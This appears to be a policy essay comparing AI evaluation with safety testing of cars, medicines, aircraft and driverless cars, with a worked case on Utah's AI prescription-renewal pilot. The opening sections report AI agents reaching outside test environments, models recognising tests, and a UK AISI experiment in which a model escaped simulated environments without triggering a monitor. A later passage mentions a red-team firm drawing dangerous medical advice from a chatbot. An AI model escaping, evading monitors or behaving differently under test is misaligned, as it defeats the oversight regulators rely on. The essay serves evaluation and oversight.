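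ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside the test environment in 21% to 32% of tests but rarely misused what they found. When the models' instructions described the environment and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Clear rules may therefore prevent much of this behaviour, but they could also have made the models suspect a test.

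The most convincing test of hacking ability is connected to the real internet, which is risky, as the July incident shows. Testers also can't be sure a test is realistic enough, because a model may recognise it without any sign of this in its output. They can partly check for this by running the same task in several versions, from obviously artificial to as realistic as possible. If the model behaves worse as the realism increases, the artificial versions overstate how well it behaves.

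### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers could also look for awareness of being tested directly in the model's internal activity. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work inside. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes will miss more.

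Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of its monitors, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator should take that seriously, since the team knows the tools best and has little reason to understate their reliability.

Even an accurate probe produces many false alarms when deception is rare. In one study cited in the position paper, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Such a probe is good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but an alarm is far too weak to prove that a model deceived anyone. A lack of alarms is also hard to interpret, because the probe was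 trained on examples of deception that researchers already knew how to produce.

### Monitoring in real use

Monitoring an AI system while people use it is the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use and renew their authorisation regularly.

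Models are also becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

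In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

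凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Old records can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic looked for more cases like its four known ones by searching its test transcripts for signs of internet access, then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but by the zero-failure arithmetic, a search that does so could still miss about half of such incidents.

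Monitoring also usually finds harm only after it has happened, which is tolerable for a leaked address but not for a catastrophe. But for modest harms, it allows regulators to compare behavior in tests with behavior in real use, the comparison that exposed Volkswagen. Suppose the telephone company finds 2 disclosures in 30,000 test requests and 12 in 30,000 similar requests from real customers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in this direction less than 1% of the time. The company could then replay the 12 live conversations as tests, using the same model and settings but invented customer records. If the agent repeatedly refuses in the replays, it may be responding to some difference between the test and the live service. Until engineers find that difference, the regulator should rely on the live figure.

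## How cars, medicines and aircraft are tested

Politicians often propose regulating AI the way governments already regulate cars, medicines and aircraft. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US senator Richard Blumenthal as saying that "AI safety is no different", and disagrees. It argues that tests in the older industries work because a causal theory connects the test to later performance, and that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has no such theory. Knowing how those industries test their products, and what their tests have missed, helps in judging this argument.

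| Product | Who states the claim | Who runs the test | What counts as failure | Who can repeat it | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | The maker | The maker | Breaking a numerical limit | Anyone who buys the car | Government spot checks and recalls |
| Cars, European Union | The maker | An official or recognised laboratory | Breaking a numerical limit | Anyone who buys the car | Checks on cars already on sale, and recalls |
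| Driverless cars, California | The operator | The operator, on public roads | A safety case that does not satisfy the regulator | Others can reanalyse the crash data | Crash reports, restrictions and suspension |
| Medicines, United States | The drug company | The company, through hospitals and clinics | No convincing benefit, or too much harm | Another research team, at great expense | Side-effect reports, further trials and withdrawal |
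| Aircraft, United States | The maker | Mostly the maker | Breaking an airworthiness rule | Mainly other countries' regulators | Fault reports, compulsory repairs and grounding |

### Self-certification, type approval and ratings

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The standards set limits, such as how far a dummy's chest may compress in a frontal crash (63 millimetres for a dummy the size of an average man), and each maker decides how to determine that its cars comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some models after they go on sale, crashes them and can order a recall.

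In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. The maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory that tests the car, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient. Since 2020, member states have also had to check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, a reform that followed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

A car that barely meets a legal limit passes just as a much safer one does. Independent ratings give makers a reason to do better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes grades from "good" to "poor". Mueller and Nolan (2016) write in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that the grades depend on how well the passenger compartment holds its shape, what the dummy's instruments record, and how the belts and airbags control the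 dummy's movement.

### Cars strengthened on one side

In 2012 IIHS introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The test imitates hitting a tree or pole outside the car's main crash structure. IIHS always put the barrier on the driver's side, because drivers often travel alone. Within four years, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of them then earned a good grade.

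IIHS then moved the barrier to the passenger's side for seven small SUVs that had earned a good grade on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good grade again. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger door came open. IIHS's *Small overlap front* confirms that Toyota had reinforced the driver's side but not the passenger's.

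Makers that strengthened only the driver's side were responding to what the test measured. This was legal, and IIHS had even encouraged makers to fix that side first if doing so let them improve more models quickly. The difference between the sides was hard to detect without another crash test. Two of the SUVs looked the same on both sides with their bumper covers off but performed much worse on the passenger's side, probably because the maker had used thicker or stronger metal only on the driver's.

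IIHS also ran an older test, with a wider overlap, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. This is probably because countries that drive on the left run the older test on the right-hand side of the car, so a maker that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it always hit the same side.

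To fix this, IIHS tested the passenger side too. From the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable result on that side to win its top award, as Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports. None of the midsize cars IIHS tested in 2017 had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). These were different models from the SUVs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the new rule caused the improvement. But a regulator who tests a chatbot only in English, or only with short conversations, should expect developers to improve its safety under those conditions first.

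### Staged permits for driverless cars

A crash test shows how well a car protects people in a collision. For a driverless car, the regulator also needs to know how often it will crash. California therefore grants permission in stages. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests first with a safety driver on board and then without one, before applying to carry the public. It must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage (500,000 for heavy trucks) and write a safety case.

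The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are involved in about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would still complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 39% of the time. The miles can reveal gross faults, but most of the assurance has to come from the safety case and from what happens after approval.

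Companies also test in simulation. Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such scenarios are useful because fatal crashes are too rare to wait for. But the scenarios come from human mistakes, so they leave out situations that people handle easily and software might not.

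### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, regularly publishes comparisons of its cars' crash record with that of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of about 1,020.

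The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figure comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

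Waymo has an interest in the result, since it sells the rides and chose the method, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common, and that comparison doesn't depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. Results also vary by crash type, with Waymo reporting 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

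The closest thing to an independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It read the crash reports, removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo saw this as confirming its own figure of 79% for its first 56.7 million miles.

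The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS relied on crash reports written by Waymo and mileage that Waymo volunteered. Waymo's page also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, but they give very different impressions of Waymo's safety in the city when read separately.

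The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two more limits of the IIHS study. First, robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Second, during the study the cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

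### A failure that the average did not reveal

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. Potter (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen such incidents.

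On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

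The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem. It excludes freeways, and it counts injuries, so a car that drove through twenty work zones without hitting anyone would add nothing to it. The ban refutes any claim that the June recall had solved the problem, but it doesn't refute Waymo's claim about city streets. The DMV called the incursions recurrent, while Waymo called them largely isolated. To choose between these descriptions, one would need to know how many closures the cars had driven around correctly.

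California's response fit the evidence well. The April rules let the DMV restrict where a company's cars may drive, so it could ban Waymo's cars from freeways and leave the company's other permissions in place. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". The DMV and Waymo could make that condition a falsification test by agreeing on a set of staged closures. If a car handled 300 varied closures without driving into a closed area, its failure rate on closures of that kind would probably be below 1%.

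### One drug trial or two

A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States has to say in advance what the medicine will do, for which patients, and how a trial will measure the effect. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the medicine or a comparison treatment, often without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. The company fixes the main outcome and the analysis before seeing the results, and US law requires most later-stage trials to appear in a public register. If the main outcome shows no benefit, the company can't easily switch to another that looks better.

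Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation is effective because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both requires tests and can refuse to let a company sell a medicine. The risk of refusal gives the company a reason to run better trials than it otherwise would. After approval, the FDA can require more trials, change the warnings or remove the medicine from the market.

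The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) give the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. A medicine that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of appearing to work in two trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000.

How much this matters depends on how many of the medicines in trials work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 do, and a trial detects a real effect 90% of the time. After one trial, 90 effective medicines pass, along with about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the medicines that pass don't work. After two trials, 81 effective medicines pass, along with fewer than one useless one. The second trials therefore reject nine effective medicines, and Prasad and Makary put their cost at $30 million to $150 million each.

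The calculation assumes that the two trials fail independently. If both compare the medicine with an outdated treatment, both can make it look better than it is, just as a filter and a permission check can rely on the same faulty list. Prasad and Makary note that even four badly designed trials can mislead. The same company also usually sponsors both trials, so the second is only partly a replication.

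In practice, two trials had stopped being the norm before the FDA announced a change. Since 1997, US law has explicitly allowed approval based on one good trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66% of the new medicines the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one trial. In February 2026 Makary, then head of the FDA, and Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, declared one trial the new default.

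Both have since left, and the policy's status is less clear than their article suggested. The FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads the draft as making one trial the default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* says it sets no explicit default but makes approval with one trial a routine option. Both articles say the FDA would judge the strength of all the evidence together. The draft also warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when a medicine seemed unlikely to work before the trial, as the calculation above shows.

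### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. US accident investigators later found that when Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator, it moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and conflicting warnings that the sensor would also cause. A congressional inquiry found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds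 to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. This is normal in aviation because the maker's engineers know the aircraft best. But late in development Boeing gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail, and key FAA engineers didn't know. An international panel concluded that the documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

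Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA reminded pilots what to do, which relied on the same assumption. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. But nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough to ground the aircraft, and it kept flying until after the second crash.

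A US law passed in 2020 addresses part of the problem by barring the FAA from delegating the approval of a critical design feature until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will react. European regulators, who would once have largely accepted the FAA's judgement, carried out their own test flights before letting the 737 MAX return to service.

### Does a test need a causal theory?

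Stanovsky and colleagues begin with how regulators choose what to test. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects people in a crash at 50 kilometres per hour should also protect them at 30. For medicines, knowing how body weight affects a dose helps researchers choose trial patients who can represent future ones. In both fields, theory helps people use a few tests to predict results in the many cases that haven't been tested.

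A deep-learning model has billions of learned numbers and may rely on any pattern that worked in training. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests. All the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", so the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. The toy might still give bomb-making instructions to a child who phrased the request differently. Since nobody knows which patterns a model relies on, they conclude that no benchmark of any size can indicate how it will behave later.

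Medicines look like a counterexample. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. The paper itself discusses thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects around 1960. The United States responded by requiring better trials, without waiting to learn how the drug caused the defects. Researchers didn't identify the protein involved until 2010.

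A trial can support a conclusion about a medicine whose mechanism is unknown, because researchers assign treatments at random. If the patients in the trial are also typical of those who will take the medicine, the result should apply to future patients too. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that some side effects have no known cause, but they reply that regulators use the best theory available and correct it after a failure, while deep learning has no theory to correct. They seem to concede a good deal here, because if a partial theory is enough for medicines, the dispute is about how incomplete a theory can be.

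Understanding how a product works reduces the amount of testing it needs. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may require additional trials when a medicine's mechanism is "nebulous". By that reasoning, a regulator should demand more tests of an AI system that nobody understands, not dismiss tests as useless.

The paper also considers testing a model on requests typical of real users. It objects that developers will adjust the model until it passes, and so fit it to the quirks of that test. This objection is strong for a benchmark that developers use repeatedly, even a hidden one, but much weaker for a fresh random sample that a regulator uses once.

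Waymo's record is mixed evidence on whether earlier results predict later behaviour. Its software relies heavily on deep learning, and the 79% reduction over the first 56.7 million miles was followed by a reduction of roughly 83% over the next 215 million. Such similar figures would be very unlikely if earlier results had no bearing on later behaviour. But the good record on city streets was a poor guide to how the cars would perform in freeway construction zones. The record is also not a pure test of deep learning, because the cars use conventional software too and can request advice from remote staff.

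The argument therefore seems too strong as a claim about all testing, but largely right about conditions that the test left out. A random sample of customers' conversations can support a claim about similar conversations without any theory of the model, but not a claim about fraudsters or next year's version, where a theory would be very useful. Tests can still be needed when the theory is good. Newton's laws are well established, but it took a crash test to reveal that one side of the RAV4 was weaker than the other.

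Carpenter and Ezell explain more convincingly why drug regulation works. A medicine is an identifiable molecule that stays the same after approval. Doctors know how to look for and count its most likely harms, such as liver damage. A new medicine is also difficult to test or sell in secret. The most capable AI models fit these conditions poorly, since developers update them often and the models could cause harms that nobody has listed.

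For dangerous uses, Stanovsky and colleagues would require a human to oversee every decision, however well the model does in tests. They recognise that the person might approve decisions without really checking them. The 737 MAX shows how serious that risk is, because Boeing also relied on pilots to correct the software and never properly checked that they could. A regulator who depends on a human reviewer should plant mistakes among the model's decisions and count how many the reviewer catches under the workload and distractions of real use.

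## A worked case: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals also relies on human reviewers at first. A patient running out of blood-pressure tablets can ask software from Doctronic for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The software asks about the patient's health and decides whether to recommend a renewal. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, but in later phases the software can send it directly. The state therefore has to learn from the first phase whether the software would be safe without the doctor.

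### How Utah suspends its rules

In 2024 Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to offer companies "regulatory mitigation agreements", in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules against one company for one service. Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026) limits the first term to 12 months and allows one 12-month extension. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

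The state announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026, but the parties had signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The published text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, includes the signatures despite its title. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to:

- act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals;
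- enforce certain telehealth rules, such as the duty to give each patient access to their medical records;
- discipline clinicians for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient.

Other laws still apply, and a patient who is harmed can sue. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement goes further than the EU's sandboxes, which mainly offer guidance and protection from fines.

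### What the software does

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else the patient takes, and whether they have any side effects, allergies or new illnesses. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also request a referral.

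The agreement lists 192 drugs, although news reports give 190 or 191. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. The software can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
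| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Sources disagree about what the number 250 counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) report that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it the same way. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but the state's later public accounts of the first phase don't mention drug classes.

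The difference matters because the agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each class would cover 2,250. With only 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs, most drugs would have one or two patients. With an uneven spread, the doctors might see many renewals for blood-pressure tablets and almost none for blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding.

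It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. The agreement requires doctors to review all of them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%.

### Evidence from urgent care

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four (99.2%). Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced them that the software could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

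Urgent care is a different task because the clinician has to work out what is wrong with someone who has just fallen ill. For a renewal, another clinician has already chosen the treatment, and the software has to notice any reason to stop or change it, such as failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. A system could be very good at treating sore throats and still miss these warning signs.

The 99.2% may also reflect a lenient standard. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This may be reasonable for minor illnesses, since two different viruses may both call for rest and fluids, but it makes the 99.2% less impressive.

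The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later acknowledged in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that missing information generally matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The urgent-care study was a reason to try the software on renewals under supervision, but it was very weak evidence that the software could handle them alone.

### Measures without pass marks

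The agreement names several measures for each phase but sets no threshold the software must meet on any of them. The first phase tracks the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add measures such as patient satisfaction and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor.

The state told the Medical Licensing Board in April that the software must show "consistent safety" before the second phase, and that the state could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed safety benchmarks. Without numerical benchmarks, nobody can say in advance which result would count as a miss. Officials could decide after seeing the data that 91% agreement, or 85%, was good enough.

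Agreement with doctors is also a poor measure of safety by itself. If doctors would approve 95 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time while missing all five patients who should have been refused. The share of those five that the software catches is more informative.

A newer Utah agreement is better in both respects. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. To move to the next phase, the software must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not have the drug. The strength of the second requirement still depends on how many such patients the pilot includes. If it includes only 20 and the software catches them all, the software's true miss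 rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewals | The first doctor agreed in 91% and wanted more information in 9% |
| Recommended renewals, after a second doctor reviewed the 9% | At least one doctor agreed in 97% |
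| Cases referred to a doctor | The doctor found 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase, so there may have been fewer than 250 patients, although the state could have extended that phase.

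The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of requests. If there were 200, the software would have recommended 144 renewals, and in about four of them neither doctor would have agreed. The true rate of such cases could then be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. With 2,000 requests, the range would be about 2% to 4%.

The 97% is also generous because the company had a second doctor review only the renewals the first had questioned. The second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had reviewed every recommendation and also questioned 9%, they would have objected to another 6% that the first doctors had accepted. Both doctors would then have agreed with the software in only 85% of cases. Under a 95% pass mark like Nolla's, the same software would pass or fail depending on which of these numbers the state used.

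In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, officials argue that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair defence of the 91% figure, since doctors differ about how much information they need. But the reviewers all worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If the software never asked about a recent hospital stay, both doctors could wrongly approve the renewal because neither knew about it. Their agreement is much better evidence that the software makes sensible decisions from the information it has than that the information is complete.

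The state welcomed the overcautious referrals and said it was in no hurry to reduce them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The overcautious referrals made up about 9% of all requests, so tuning could raise the approval rate from 72% to as much as 81%. The extra approvals would come from the cases the software had classed as most doubtful, so the tuned version would need a new test.

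About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between doctors and the software as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This record is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but a doctor was approving every renewal at the time, so it provides little evidence of what the software would have done alone.

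### Attacks on the public chatbot

Doctronic also runs a free public chatbot that answers health questions. The security firm Mindgard got it to give dangerous medical advice. The reply was that the Utah pilot works differently from the public chatbot.

The reply is reasonable up to a point, since the renewal service may authorise only drugs on its list, whatever a chatbot might say. In its status update, the state's AI office acknowledged that outside red-teamers had found potential vulnerabilities. It judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and said that hard stops prevented the software from dispensing controlled substances.

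Some patients, however, might lie to get a drug that is on the list but dangerous for them. Mindgard's result is a good reason to attack the renewal service too, though it doesn't refute a claim about that service. Testers could use invented patients, disconnect the service from the pharmacy, and count how many attacks end in a renewal that the software should have refused. If the pilot is different from what Mindgard tested, this would be an easy way to show it.

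### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it was running. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

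The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also offered to share the pilot's data with the board.

This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but not to the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases. The doctors' review makes the first phase safer whether or not the software works well. To answer the board, the state would have to say what evidence would justify removing that review.

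The state's May memorandum adds that doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill without a doctor's approval. Requiring Doctronic to obtain every patient's full health record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services. The requirement could also exclude patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults and may benefit most. The office instead proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and record why patients declined both.

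The comparison with existing services is fair, and critics sometimes overlook the harm to patients who run out of medicine. But the memorandum is less convincing when it argues that records add little because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It gives metformin and statins, both on the list, as examples of drugs for which test results are relevant. It also proposes requiring laboratory results for the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that reduce clotting.

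The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several other drugs. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped some damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Yet the company had taken out malpractice insurance that held its software to a doctor's standard. The state's slides list one drug removed, clearer liability terms and better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot.

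These changes are probably the best evidence that the sandbox worked as supervision. But they came mainly from clinicians reading the drug list and officials reading the contract, rather than from the pilot's results. Much of this review could have happened before the first patient used the software.

Other doctors remained worried. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

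### Outside evaluators

On 5 October 2026 the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators and three new pilots. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings. The state had about 40 more proposals to consider, and an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts now helps it.

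For Doctronic, the slides describe an independent evaluation and "third-party validation of reported data". These could be very different, because validation might only confirm that the doctors agreed with the software in 91% of cases. To find out whether they were right to agree, the evaluators would need new doctors who don't work for Doctronic and can't see the software's recommendation before making their own.

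In one of the new pilots, August AI's software will also renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state could compare the two companies' systems by giving both the same 300 invented patients who should not get a renewal. The tester would know the correct answer for each patient and any facts the software has to ask for, so the test wouldn't depend on what the software happened to collect. A system that caught all 300 would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar patients.

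### The claim as it should have stood

Doctronic proposed to show that its software was clinically equivalent to ordinary care. A testable version of this claim might be: "When a patient in Utah asks for a listed drug, at most 1 in 100 renewals the software recommends is unsafe."

| Part | In the agreement | In a testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Doctronic's AI, with regular updates | One registered version; a new model, question or approval threshold makes a new version |
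| Conditions of use | Renewals of 192 drugs for Utah patients | The same, counting one renewal per patient |
| Property | "Clinical equivalency" | Unsafe means that at least two of three independent doctors, using the patient's full health record, would have refused |
| Numerical limit | None | 1 in 100 |
| Confidence level | None | 95% |
| Refuting observation | None | 16 or more unsafe renewals in 1,000 |
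| Consequence | The state may ask for a plan or end the agreement | A doctor approves every renewal until a new version passes |

Software exactly at the limit would produce 16 or more unsafe renewals less than 5% of the time, while software with twice the permitted rate would do so about 85% of the time. Four or fewer unsafe renewals would support the claim with 95% confidence. A count from 5 to 15 would be inconclusive, and doctors would keep reviewing every renewal.

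The agreement's first phase is too short for this claim, because even after 250 clean renewals the rate could be as high as 1.2%. The second phase is long enough, but patients would then receive the drugs before a doctor reviewed the renewals. Completing the 1,000 reviews first would be safer, but it would take more of doctors' time, and the independent doctors would have to interview patients who have no health record.

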